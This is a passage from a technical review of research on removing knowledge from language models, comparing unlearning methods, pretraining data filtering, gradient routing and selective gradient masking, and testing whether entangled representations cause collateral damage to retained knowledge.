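| Language generation | 100.0 | 77.8 | 50.60 |

Removing a broad capability generally does more damage to other abilities than removing a narrow one. Removing language generation did far more damage than removing arithmetic, even though it reduced accuracy on the targeted capability far less, so how thoroughly each capability was removed can't explain the difference. Fu and colleagues attribute it to circuitry that language generation shares with many other abilities.

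Perplexity exaggerates the contrast, though. Predicting text is close to language generation itself, so part of the rise to 50.60 is the intended effect. Wikipedia articles contain little arithmetic, so removing arithmetic would barely affect perplexity even if related skills suffered. The average score on a separate set of questions covering all 24 capabilities is a fairer measure. It fell from 0.497 to 0.415 when language generation was removed, rose slightly when arithmetic was removed, and fell furthest, to 0.379, when common-sense reasoning was removed.

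Many of the removals were also weak. Accuracy fell by less than 5 points, or rose, for five of the 24 capabilities, and most test sets had only a few dozen questions. The apparently perfect removal of arithmetic is doubtful for a different reason. Fu and colleagues count an answer as right if the model gives it a higher probability than one wrong answer, so a model that couldn't do arithmetic should score about 50%. To score zero, a model must give the wrong answer a higher probability every time, which it could hardly do without still distinguishing the two. The training loss, as written, rewards this outcome because it keeps falling after the answers become equally likely.

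Fu and colleagues also varied the rank from 1 to 8. Using more directions did not strengthen the removal, and they conclude that capabilities occupy only a few dimensions. But common-sense accuracy fell by 21 points at rank 2 and by 3 points at each of the other ranks, which looks more like noise than a property of the capability.

### Whether location helps removal

If damage comes from changing weights that other knowledge needs, finding the right weights first should reduce it. Lee, Hwang et al. (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, tested this assumption in controlled experiments and concluded that it does not hold. However, Torkzadehmahani et al. (2025), in *Improved Localized Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Memorization*, reported a better trade-off between forgetting and accuracy when they fine-tuned only the parameters they identified as critical.

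Guo, Syed and colleagues argue in *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) that the answer depends on which components the search is designed to find. A circuit is a group of components that carry out a task together. In the circuit for recalling an athlete's sport, early feed-forward layers retrieve the sport when the model processes the name, and later components turn that information into the model's answer. Methods that trace effects on the output tend to find the later components. Changing these can block one route to the model's answer while leaving the fact available through other routes.

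To locate the lookup layers, Guo and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read an athlete's sport from each layer's activations and found where the classifiers' accuracy rose sharply. In three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, they then edited only the selected components to replace the sports of 16 or 64 athletes. To test whether the original knowledge was only suppressed, they retrained each model on the true sports of half the athletes and tested it on the others. Retraining recovered about 20% of the lost accuracy when they had edited the lookup layers, and up to 63% when they had edited components found by output tracing.

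The advantage shrank when the target grew. When Guo and colleagues changed the sport of every basketball, baseball or football player, most choices of components performed about equally well, though the lookup layers did slightly better on multiple-choice questions. The larger target may not be the reason, because this task also gave every athlete the same new answer, golf. Still, the clearest evidence that location helps comes from tests on at most 64 facts.

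A map of which components matter in the original model may also become outdated during removal. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) finds that gradient-based methods better identify the components that will matter after the weights have changed.

Proud and Fram tested four localization methods and found no clear advantage over untargeted edits:

- **VPD** splits a model's weights into components. Proud and Fram added a reward for components whose removal suppressed one fact without harming others. They tried six settings on each of 34 facts in a 67-million-parameter model, and no setting worked. Weak edits left the fact intact, and stronger ones damaged neighbouring facts or general text. Different facts sometimes led to the same components.
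- **tPD** looks for weight components related to a chosen target. On facts about film directors, deleting the selected components was more specific than deleting random ones, clearly in one run and slightly in another. Accuracy fell from 0.90 only to between 0.66 and 0.70 before neighbouring film facts suffered.
- **PISCES** edits weights using features related to a concept. After Proud and Fram removed knowledge of Harry Potter or Ireland, the models resisted relearning better than most models edited with RMU. But several models also resisted relearning after the same edit to randomly chosen features, even though it had removed less.
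- **Embedding resets** erase the vectors that represent particular names at the model's input. Resetting 140 of them lowered recall to 0.06, and inserting vectors from another model raised it to as much as 0.82. The inserted vectors brought facts with them, however. They also raised recall from 0.03 to 0.60 in a model trained without text about those names.

The random controls matter most for PISCES. They show that its resistance to relearning may come from the editing operation itself, so the resistance is not clear evidence that the features marked where the knowledge was stored. The controls were incomplete and did not always match the amount of damage, so Proud and Fram consider the result inconclusive.

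Nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a fact, which is a difficulty for all these methods. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) built models in which they did know. They trained OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on the personal details of invented people, divided into three groups to forget and three to retain. Each group's details could update only its own random 5% of the eligible weights, while general text could update all the weights.

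Precision here is the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the forget groups showed stronger signs of change than one from elsewhere, so 0.5 is chance. SimNPO, a version of NPO, made the model forget email addresses almost as well as the best method did, but its precision was only 0.515. AlphaEdit could not separate similar details at all, and stronger settings lowered forget and retain performance almost equally.

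Boglioni and colleagues then restricted gradient difference to the weights at the true location. Its precision was 0.915. The method removed the target knowledge well, preserved the knowledge meant to be retained, and resulted in the fewest leaked email addresses after further fine-tuning. SimNPO was equally resistant to leaking phone numbers and driver's licence numbers.

These results are compatible with the failures that Lee, Hwang and colleagues report, because knowing the true location can help even if current methods cannot find it. LACUNA may also make the search unusually hard, since it scatters each group's details over random weights unrelated to the model's structure. The method given the true location also has an artificial advantage, because LACUNA puts the forget and retain details in separate weights, which ordinary training does not guarantee.

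## Models trained so that a domain is missing or separable

A developer who controls training can leave a domain's text out of the training data, or steer the domain's knowledge into reserved weights and delete them afterwards. Neither method requires searching for the weights that hold the domain. Models of both kinds also help explain the damage caused by removing a domain after ordinary training. If a model that never saw biology is slightly worse at chemistry, then some of the chemistry loss after removing biology comes from not knowing biology, and the removal method causes only the rest.

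### Separating unavoidable damage from the method's damage

Suppose a developer measures the loss on a retained subject in three models: one trained on everything, one trained without the target domain, and one that learned the domain and then went through unlearning. The total damage from unlearning splits into two parts:

$$L_{\text{unlearned}} - L_{\text{full}} = (L_{\text{filtered}} - L_{\text{full}}) + (L_{\text{unlearned}} - L_{\text{filtered}})$$

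The first bracket measures how much the retained subject depends on the missing text, and the second measures the additional damage from the unlearning method. If the losses were 2.50 for the full model, 2.53 for the filtered one and 2.65 for the unlearned one, the missing text would account for 0.03 of the increase and the method for 0.12.

The Wikipedia models that Shilov and colleagues trained give an estimate of the first bracket. The researchers fitted a curve relating loss to training compute for unfiltered models of four sizes, then used it to convert each loss into a compute penalty. When they dropped only the biology articles, which made up 3.7% of the training tokens, the penalty on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment was 7%, meaning that an unfiltered model trained with 7% less compute would do equally well. On culture, geography and history, the filtered model did as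 well as an unfiltered model with 10% more compute, because it was trained for the same number of steps on the remaining articles.

The filtered model gives only an approximate lower bound on unavoidable damage. Its extra training on other text hides some of the damage, while any harmless text the filter discards by mistake adds to it. A model trained on the biology articles may have learned something general from them, such as how to follow a technical argument. An excellent unlearning method could preserve that general ability and do less damage than the filter.

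### Filtering whole documents

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to WMDP's biology questions. They had a language model extract key terms from the 24,453 documents in WMDP's biology forget set. Their strong filter discarded every training document that contained at least two of these terms. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. A weaker version used a classifier to keep harmless documents that the strong filter would have discarded in the final stage, which reduced the share removed there to 4.96%.

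O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered model until it scored 50% on WMDP's biology questions. Random guessing would score 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. They therefore also used a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others, on which the filtered models scored no better than chance. On multiple-choice questions that other models could not guess from the options alone, filtering also lowered scores, but less than circuit breaking, an unlearning method that redirects a model's activations on harmful text.

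They found no net loss on tests outside biology. Their general tests also included high-school and college biology, and they describe the effects on general capabilities as minor. However, they excluded virology and medical genetics from the tests of retained knowledge because these subjects overlap with WMDP. RMU did some of its worst damage in introductory virology, so these results don't show how much of that loss a filtered model would share.

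The filtered models were much harder to retrain than unlearned ones. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on WMDP's biology documents for 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens, and report that the models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with earlier safeguards. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not raise the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology. One would expect this if circuit breaking suppresses knowledge and filtering prevents the model from acquiring it.

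Filtering sometimes has a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) filtered out harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33% relative to random guessing, while the model kept its beneficial capabilities.

### Filtering individual tokens

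Document filters are imprecise because many harmless documents contain a little of the target domain. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to keep models from learning medicine while preserving their knowledge of biology. About 77% of the documents in their training data, a collection of educational web pages, contained at least one medical token. Their document classifier flagged 18% of the documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical.

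They instead trained a classifier to label each token and filtered the medical ones in two ways. Loss masking leaves these tokens in the text but does not train the model to predict them. Token removal also replaces them with a placeholder, so the model can't read them either.

To measure the side effects of filtering more text, Rathi and Radford trained 521-million-parameter models on data from which they had filtered between 3% and 50% of all tokens. At the same loss on medical text, filtering individual tokens gave a lower loss on biology than filtering whole documents. More aggressive filtering made the models even worse at medicine, but also worse at everything else. Using larger models partly offset this, because they could learn the retained subjects from less text.

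This experiment varies the share of text removed over a wide range, but the target is always medicine. As the threshold drops, the classifier also discards tokens that are less likely to be medical, so at least some of the extra damage at high fractions comes from losing harmless text. The results don't show what would happen if the target became broader.

With the classifier at its most accurate setting, token removal left the largest models, which had 1.8 billion parameters, with a medical loss that an unfiltered model could match using 1/7,000 of the compute. After document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. The filtered models scored close to chance on questions from two medical exams. When asked how adults usually get botulism, a model trained with loss masking answered that the causes were bullying, peer pressure and social media. Token filtering lowered biology scores slightly and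 had no effect on other sciences or the humanities.

Rathi and Radford also fine-tuned the models on medical text until they matched the unfiltered model. This took 13 times as many tokens after token removal as after unlearning with RMU, 3 times as many after loss masking, and only 1.5 times as many after document filtering. On Wikipedia biology, Shilov and colleagues had found a 6.5-fold advantage for their weaker document filter. The difference may arise because most of Rathi and Radford's documents still contained medical passages, so their model could have learned some medicine and had less to relearn.

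### Gradient routing

A filter cannot remove text that its classifier misses. To try to solve this problem, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced gradient routing (*Gradient Routing*, 2024), which trains the model on the target text but controls which weights learn from it.

In the forward pass of each training step, the model predicts the next token. In the backward pass, the training algorithm calculates a gradient for every weight, which determines how that weight should change to improve the prediction. Gradient routing leaves the forward pass unchanged but multiplies some of the gradients by a mask that depends on the text. Gradients can't pass through the parts of the model where the mask is zero.

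Cloud and colleagues first tested their method for making a domain separable on a model with 28 million parameters, trained on children's stories. They targeted stories containing words such as "forest" or "tree", which made up about a fifth of the data. They added neurons to the model and routed learning from the target stories into them. After training, they deleted those neurons and briefly trained the model on other stories to repair the damage. When they withheld some of the labels marking target stories, their method removed more of the model's ability on those stories than filtering the training data did. But performance on the other stories fell in proportion to the amount of text they had routed.

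They then trained a model with 0.7 billion parameters and routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons initially raised the loss on general web text by 1.94, more than the 1.69 increase on WMDP's biology documents. The removal became selective only after a short round of training on general text and a little more on two of the biology documents. The remaining increases were 0.03 on the web text and a modest 0.18 on the biology documents.

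### Selective gradient masking

Shilov and colleagues developed a variant called selective gradient masking (SGTM). In each of the 16 layers of their Wikipedia model, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward neurons for biology. They treated three groups of articles differently during training.

| Articles | Weights used for the prediction | Weights that learn |
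|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | All | Reserved weights only |
| A random 10% of the others | All except the reserved weights | All except the reserved weights |
| The remaining 90% of the others | All | All |

For a biology article, SGTM calculates all the gradients as usual and then sets those for the ordinary weights to zero. In its simplest form, the update with step size $\eta$ is

$$\theta_{\text{reserved}} \leftarrow \theta_{\text{reserved}} - \eta\,\nabla_{\theta_{\text{reserved}}} L, \qquad \theta_{\text{other}} \leftarrow \theta_{\text{other}}$$

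Training on the second group prepares the rest of the model to work without the reserved weights. The model trains normally on the third group, which may include biology that the labels missed. After training, the developer sets all the reserved weights to zero.

Cloud and colleagues' original method masks gradients earlier in the calculation, as they pass backward through the activations. This also changes the gradients that reach other weights and lets some target knowledge into weights that the developer won't delete. When Shilov and colleagues tested the method on Wikipedia, the fully trained model was only about as good as a filtered model 20% of the way through training.

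### Absorption of unlabelled text

Reserved weights can also store knowledge from unlabelled target text, an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. In one experiment, they routed only the token "California" to a single entry of a model's activations, and that entry also became associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento.

A simplified example shows why this can happen. Suppose the correct output is 1, and the model's output is the sum of contributions from the reserved and ordinary weights. Labelled text has already raised the reserved contribution to 0.9, while the ordinary one is still 0. The model's error on an unlabelled biology text is then only 0.1. If both sets of weights learn at the same rate, each contribution rises by 0.05 to correct it. Deleting the reserved weights leaves an output of 0.05, whereas a model without reserved weights would have learned to output 1 from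 the unlabelled text.

The explanation holds only if the reserved weights are active when the model reads unlabelled text. Cloud and colleagues also tested an older design that keeps these weights switched off for unlabelled text, and they found no absorption.

To measure how much knowledge leaks into the ordinary weights, Shilov and colleagues trained small models on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the domain to remove, and left some of the Spanish text unlabelled. With 20% unlabelled, a model with 64 million parameters was trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After deletion, it performed about as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so less than 1% of the information had leaked. Leakage stayed at or below 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish text unlabelled, and it fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.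 Filtering the data with the same labels missing would leave all the unlabelled Spanish text in the training set.

Spanish is an unusually easy target because it shares few words with English and the researchers hid labels at random. Labelling errors in biology are less random, since the biology a classifier misses is often in articles on medicine or chemistry. Absorption may then cause collateral damage. If the model uses the reserved weights to process a passage about cells in an article on cancer, deleting those weights also removes part of its knowledge of cancer.

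Wybitul and colleagues used SGTM to vary entanglement and found that the internal representations of neighbouring subjects drifted away from those of unrelated subjects, although SGTM treated both groups identically. They suspect the cause is absorption of the unlabelled biology in articles on the neighbouring subjects.

### SGTM and filtering on Wikipedia biology

Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM with a weak filter, which drops only biology, and a strict filter, which also drops the three neighbouring subjects. The table gives compute penalties in percent. The goal is a high penalty on biology, and a negative penalty means the model did better than the unfiltered model.

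| Method | Biology | Neighbouring subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95 | 7 | −10 |
| Strict filter | 96 | 67 | −15 |
| SGTM | 99 | 38 | 5–6 |

SGTM removed the most biology but did much more damage to neighbouring subjects than the weak filter. Some of the extra 31 points of damage may result from removing biology that the weak filter left in medical and chemical articles. At any given loss on neighbouring subjects during training, SGTM had a higher biology loss than either filter, so its trade-off was better despite the greater final damage.

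The 5–6% in the table understates SGTM's loss of general knowledge, because a developer who used the weak filter instead could have gained the equivalent of 10% more compute. In the Spanish experiment with perfect labels, filtering removed as much of the target knowledge as SGTM and preserved more of the rest. SGTM is therefore most useful when a developer expects the classifier to miss target text.

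The SGTM model also needed as much biology text to recover its biology knowledge as the strictly filtered model did, and about seven times as much as a model treated with RMU. Its weaker general performance could explain part of this, so Shilov and colleagues repeated the test with less-trained filtered models that matched it on general knowledge. The SGTM model then recovered at about the same rate as the weakly filtered one. Its biology loss fell faster at the beginning, so SGTM had probably removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

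Removing military topics instead of biology produced the same pattern. All the Wikipedia experiments used models with 254 million parameters or fewer and measured only loss. It is unknown whether the models could still answer hard biology questions, because models this small are too weak for such tests.

### What happens as the domain widens

Barez and colleagues argued that a model can rebuild a removed capability from harmless knowledge. If so, removing only bioweapons text may not be enough. Cloud and colleagues point out that a filter broad enough to prevent such rebuilding could make the model useless at biology. They hope routing allows a narrower removal, but acknowledge that removing a capability may necessarily harm others entangled with it.

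Expanding the Wikipedia filter from one subject to four raised the biology penalty by only one point, while the penalty on the three newly filtered subjects rose from 7% to 67%. General knowledge improved slightly. This is evidence that widening a filter need not damage distant subjects, at least when there is enough other text to replace what was removed. A developer who has already used all the available text would have no such replacement.

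Two steps are too few to show whether damage accelerates, and each step changes which subjects count as retained. A better test would widen the filter gradually, for example from virology to all of biology and then to medicine, and measure the same unfiltered subjects each time.

The effect of removing a wider domain with SGTM has to be inferred. The ordinary weights learn nothing from labelled target text, so they miss 3.7% of the training tokens when the target is biology. This share is not far below the measured compute penalty of 5–6%, and it fits the proportional damage that Cloud and colleagues observed. If the missed training is the main cause, the damage would grow in proportion to the domain, and a domain that makes up 30% of the text would carry a compute penalty of about 30% or more.

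Limited space in the reserved weights could make this estimate too optimistic. Before deletion, the Wikipedia model already had a compute penalty of 85% on biology, so it had never learned the subject well. With four times as many reserved neurons and looser masking, the penalty before deletion fell to 30%, but the penalty after deletion also fell, to 88%. Shilov and colleagues changed several settings at once, so it is unclear how much the extra neurons contributed. A wider domain would probably need more reserved weights, and deleting more weights might do more harm.

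Several separate modules may work better than one large one. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes a model with a core for general knowledge and several small modules, each trained on one type of data. Switching off different modules made the model behave approximately like five separately filtered models. This suggests developers can reserve weights for several domains at once, but the paper doesn't test what happens as a single domain grows.

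### Choosing the domain before training

Both approaches require a developer to know in advance what to remove. A developer who discovers a new danger after training would have to start again. Rathi and Radford found that filtering was about ten times less effective when it began 40% of the way through training.

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) offers a way to postpone the choice. The method starts with a trained mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many feed-forward blocks, called experts. It adds new experts and uses selective gradient masking to move hazardous knowledge into them, so that the developer can leave them out of the public model. Some of the knowledge remains in the original weights, and the method applies a light round of RMU to it. This step may only suppress the remaining knowledge, with the weaknesses RMU has elsewhere.

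### Knowledge supplied during use

A model trained without hazardous knowledge may still be able to use that knowledge when it appears in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to help write 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers, and their filtered models performed well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract. They point out that the model may add little in such cases, because anyone who can give it the right document can also read it. This is less reassuring if the model can reason about the document better than its user.

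O'Brien argues in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that filtering alone is not enough for models with public weights, and that aggressive filtering will stop working as models become more capable. Rathi and Radford found instead that filtering became more effective as their models grew to 1.8 billion parameters. But they too suspect that much larger models could learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses, or from a few documents in the prompt.

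## Tests of entanglement as the cause of collateral damage

Wybitul and colleagues used selective gradient masking (SGTM) to train six models that separated biology from other subjects to different degrees, then applied the same three unlearning methods to each. Under two of the methods, the most separated models lost about a quarter as much of the knowledge they were supposed to keep as the ordinary model did. This is the most direct evidence so far that entanglement causes collateral damage. But every test targeted the same body of biology, so the experiment can't show whether entanglement also makes damage accelerate as the target grows.

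### Four meanings of entanglement

Researchers use the word "entanglement" for at least four things, and evidence about one may not apply to the others.

Two pieces of knowledge have overlapping representations if texts about them produce similar activations. Wybitul and colleagues measured this overlap, partly with a score from *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues, 2024).

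Two pieces of knowledge can also share weights or processing pathways, so that a change made for one affects the other. Cheng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, traced the pathways that a model uses for each fact. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, compared the weight updates for different facts. For a single token, the update to a weight matrix is the product of a gradient $g$ and an incoming activation $a$. The similarity between two updates is therefore

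$$\cos(g_1a_1^T,\; g_2a_2^T) = \cos(g_1,g_2)\,\cos(a_1,a_2)$$

If the gradients are at right angles, the updates are too, even when the activations are almost identical, so overlapping representations do not necessarily cause damage on their own.

Facts may also appear together in the training text, which could give them overlapping representations in the model. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, varied how closely a text mixed facts to forget with facts to keep. Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, scored questions by how often the names in them appear together in books or articles. Neither study measured the overlap inside the model.

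Finally, one fact may follow from others. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* gives the example of a model that no longer recalls that Mount Fuji is a volcano but can work it out from the crater at its summit. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, tried to remove the supporting facts as well. Logical dependence between facts does not vary with the model that stores them. It can lead a developer to remove more knowledge on purpose, whereas the losses caused by shared representations and weights are accidental.

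### Six models with graded separation

Wybitul and colleagues trained six models, each with 254 million parameters, on the same Wikipedia articles. They began with ordinary training and switched to SGTM for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the steps. They did not delete the reserved weights afterwards, because they wanted SGTM only for its effect on separation.

To check that effect, they averaged each test text's final-layer activations into a single vector and compared the vectors for biology with those for other subjects. The entanglement score from Zhao and colleagues divides the spread within the two groups by the distance between them:

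$$\text{ES} = \frac{\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i\in R}\|\phi_i-\mu_R\|^2+\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{j\in F}\|\phi_j-\mu_F\|^2}{\frac{1}{2}\left(\|\mu_R-\mu\|^2+\|\mu_F-\mu\|^2\right)}$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the vector for one text, $\mu_R$ and $\mu_F$ are the averages for the retain and forget sets, and $\mu$ is the overall average. Suppose each vector is a single number and the retain texts are at 0 and 2. If the forget texts are at 9 and 11, the score is about 0.1. If they are at 1 and 3, it is 8.

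Wybitul and colleagues also used two measures that compare the groups' whole shape. Maximum mean discrepancy compares their averages after a nonlinear transformation. The sliced Wasserstein distance projects both groups onto 512 random directions and measures how far one group's points would have to move to match the other's.

Biology moved away from other subjects on all three measures as the share of SGTM steps rose. Most of the change came between 40% and 60%, so the six models fall into two groups of three, with biology more separated in the group with higher shares. The drift between the retained subjects and biology's neighbours, which absorption may explain, was a quarter to a third as large.

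The three unlearning methods work very differently. Weighted gradient ascent lowers the probability the model assigns to biology text, with somewhat less weight on words that are already improbable, while also training on retained text. Weight divergence regularization uses no biology text. It trains on retained text and rewards distance from the original weights. RMU scrambles the activations that biology text produces. None of the methods used any information about how the models were trained.

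The table compares the ordinary model with the more separated group after unlearning had raised biology loss by 0.4. Each number is the ordinary model's increase in loss on text it was meant to keep, divided by the more separated group's increase.

| Method | Retained subjects | Neighbouring subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 | About 4 |
| Weight divergence regularization | About 1.3, within the margin of error | Same order, within the margin of error |
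| RMU | About 4 | No clear order |

Weighted gradient ascent gives the clearest result, because its trade-off curves fall into the same two groups as the separation measures. The neighbouring subjects are a useful extra test, since no method trained on them. RMU fits less well, because the model with 20% SGTM steps did about as well as the more separated group even though its representations had hardly separated. RMU also did so little damage that small differences are hard to measure.

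The effect may be weak under weight divergence regularization because this method never uses biology text. It therefore can't target its changes at biology and has little opportunity to benefit from the separation.

Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that they could not change only entanglement, because SGTM may also alter other properties of a model. For example, SGTM concentrates biology knowledge in a few reserved weights, and an unlearning method may do less damage because its gradients lead it to those weights. The experiment therefore probably varied both how much representations overlapped and how much weights were shared, although the three measures cover only representations.

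Weaker initial learning could also account for part of the SGTM model's advantage. Shilov and colleagues' model had learned biology poorly even before they deleted the reserved weights, and Zhao and colleagues found that most algorithms unlearn weakly memorized examples more easily. A comparison with ordinary models trained on less biology, matched for biology loss before unlearning, would help rule this out.

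### Changing what the model must forget

Earlier experiments kept the model fixed and changed the data. Zhao and colleagues built forget sets with low, medium and high entanglement scores for image classifiers. Unlearning became harder as the score rose, and the effect was much larger for some algorithms than for others. But forget sets that differ in entanglement also contain different examples, which may be harder to unlearn for other reasons.

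Wu and colleagues used different kinds of text to teach a model the same 862 facts about 100 invented people, then tried to remove about 100 of the facts. In one version, the model learned each fact from its own short descriptions. In another, it learned from paragraphs that combined all the facts about a person, such as their birthplace, job and relatives.

The score for each removal is the area under a curve of retained knowledge against forgotten knowledge. A score of 0.5 means the model loses both kinds of knowledge at the same rate, and higher scores are better. The table gives the results for gradient ascent.

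| Model | Facts learned separately | Facts woven into paragraphs | Woven paragraphs, all facts about 12 people removed | Paragraphs with one sentence per fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.57 |

When the paragraphs combined facts, gradient ascent could not remove some and keep the others. Removing everything about 12 people worked better, even though this meant removing 102 facts instead of 100, so the number of facts removed can't explain the difference.

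Weaker learning can't explain gradient ascent's lower score with woven paragraphs either. Llama2-7B gave unseen descriptions of the facts an average probability of 0.46 after learning from woven paragraphs and 0.47 after learning each fact from a single description. Yet gradient ascent scored 0.49 with woven paragraphs and 0.63 with single descriptions.

Putting each fact in its own sentence recovered most of the loss, even though the facts stayed in the same paragraph. Facts that appear together are therefore less of a problem than facts that share the same wording. The unlearning examples also described one fact at a time, so they looked more like the separate sentences than the woven paragraphs, which may be a simpler explanation. Wu and colleagues attribute the difficulty to entangled representations, but they would need to measure the activations to distinguish these explanations.

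In a later version of the paper, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026) also report that teaching the target facts in several wordings made them harder to remove, while teaching the retained facts in several wordings made removal more selective. The same unlearning seems to do less damage to retained facts that the model has learned well.

### Changing how the algorithm uses the overlap

Another approach is to keep the model and the data fixed and stop the algorithm from acting on what the facts have in common. Sondej and Yang first measured how much facts can have in common. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, they calculated the update that makes "Paris" less likely after "The capital of France is". This update was 84% similar to the corresponding one for Madrid and Spain, and around 8% similar to those for unrelated facts, such as the chemical composition of salt or diamond.

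There are many ways to make "Paris" less likely, including damaging the model's grasp of what a capital is. Sondej and Yang's method, CIR, tries to leave such general knowledge alone. For each matrix, it finds the average activation $m$, scaled to length 1, and the directions $c_1,\dots,c_k$ along which activations vary most. It then subtracts them before calculating the update:

$$a' = a-(a\cdot m)\,m, \qquad a_{\text{pure}} = a'-\sum_{i=1}^{k}(a'\cdot c_i)\,c_i$$

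CIR does the same to the gradients. In their main experiments, Sondej and Yang removed 24 directions from the activations and 36 from the gradients. What remains of the activations and gradients should mostly be specific to the target fact.

The main reported result is that CIR lowered accuracy on WMDP's biology questions 80 times as much as the best competing method, measured after an attempt to retrain the model. That ratio is hard to interpret because the competing method produced almost no lasting reduction. CIR also used a new loss function, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing common directions.

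One of their smaller tests isolates the effect of removing the directions that many texts share. They applied an older loss function, from circuit breaking, to layers 6 to 12 of Llama-3.1-8B and stopped when loss on general text had risen by 0.5%. After retraining, accuracy on the cybersecurity questions was 57.2%. When they removed the common directions and kept the same loss function and limit, accuracy after retraining was 43.7%. Avoiding those directions let the algorithm remove more of the capability for the same general damage.

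This result supports the view that overlap causes damage through the update rule. It is weaker evidence about closely related knowledge, because the damage limit was based on Wikipedia text on all kinds of subjects. CIR may still damage knowledge of harmless virology, which has much more in common with the target.

### Pathways through the model and connections in the text

Cheng and colleagues asked whether a model's internal pathways can predict which facts will be hard to remove. For each TOFU question, they identified the connections between components that mattered most for the answer. They then compared this circuit with two reference circuits, one from examples that unlearning removed easily and one from examples that resisted it. If the similarities to these are $s_E$ and $s_H$, the difficulty score is

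$$\text{CUD} = \frac{1-s_E}{(1-s_E)+(1-s_H)}$$

On a scale where 1 is hardest, a fact with a similarity of 0.8 to the easy circuit and 0.4 to the hard one would score 0.25. Easy facts tended to use short routes through the early and middle layers, while hard facts relied on deeper routes spread over more connections.

The researchers used the scores to choose easy and hard forget sets. Averaged over four unlearning methods, with the settings unchanged, the forgetting score was 61.1 on the easy sets and 43.7 on the hard ones. Retained performance was 68.0 after unlearning the easy sets and 64.3 after unlearning the hard ones. Unlearning the hard sets caused more damage even though the model forgot less of them, and the gap in retained performance would probably be wider at equal forgetting.

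Cheng and colleagues suggest that facts that are hard to remove are more entangled with the rest of the model. But the score compares a target fact only with other target facts, so it doesn't measure how much of that fact's circuit is also used by retained knowledge. A fact could be hard to remove because the model stores it in several places, even if those places are separate from everything else.

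Connections in the training text have no consistent effect on forgetting. Shah and colleagues built networks of names from the Harry Potter books and from Wikipedia articles about US senators. They gave a question a higher score if it contained more names close to the network's main figures. Before unlearning, models answered high-scoring questions more accurately, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.51 between score and accuracy.

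The correlations were weaker but still positive, at 0.16 to 0.33, after a method that trains the model to give generic answers. They became negative, at −0.14 to −0.25, after gradient ascent with a term to protect other outputs, meaning that well-connected facts tended to survive worse than others instead of better. Shah and colleagues suggest that gradient ascent repeatedly disturbs weights that many of the target facts share.

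They also rewrote questions to change the score. Naming more people or events raised accuracy from 0.11 to 0.69 under the first method and lowered it from 0.13 to 0.04 under gradient ascent. They treat this as evidence that entanglement causes the difference. But the rewriting changes only the question, not the model, and an extra name may simply be a hint. The study also measured how much of the target survived, so it provides no direct evidence about damage to retained knowledge.

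### Other causes of damage

Weight norms grow over a long series of edits, which can degrade a model whether or not its facts are entangled. An entangled model might need larger weight changes to reach the same level of forgetting, so entanglement could cause some of its damage through this growth. Wybitul and colleagues did not compare the sizes of those changes, but separation helped least under the method designed to move the weights as far as possible, which suggests that large weight changes also cause damage of their own.

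Overshooting is a well-supported cause of damage in many other experiments. When Wang and colleagues made five passes through a forget set, most of the forgetting came in the first two or three. Under gradient ascent, the model kept its original answer on about 92% of nearby facts after the first pass and 74% after the last. Sondej and Yang examined 50 unlearning runs and found that removal achieved before general loss had risen by 0.1% survived retraining, while later removal was mostly reversible. Continued unlearning can therefore cause damage without permanently removing anything. Overshooting can't easily explain the result from Wybitul and colleagues, because they compared all the models at the same rise in biology loss and stopped runs that went too far.

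Poor retain data explains part of the damage near the target. Xu and colleagues tested an unlearning method on Llama3-8B with and without extra sampling of the retained examples closest to the forget set. The original model scored 87.6 on nearby knowledge. After unlearning, it scored 61.6 with uniform sampling and 67.7 with the extra sampling, while forgetting stayed about the same. With a second training algorithm, the scores were 65.3 and 71.1. The extra sampling recovered about a quarter of the loss in both cases.

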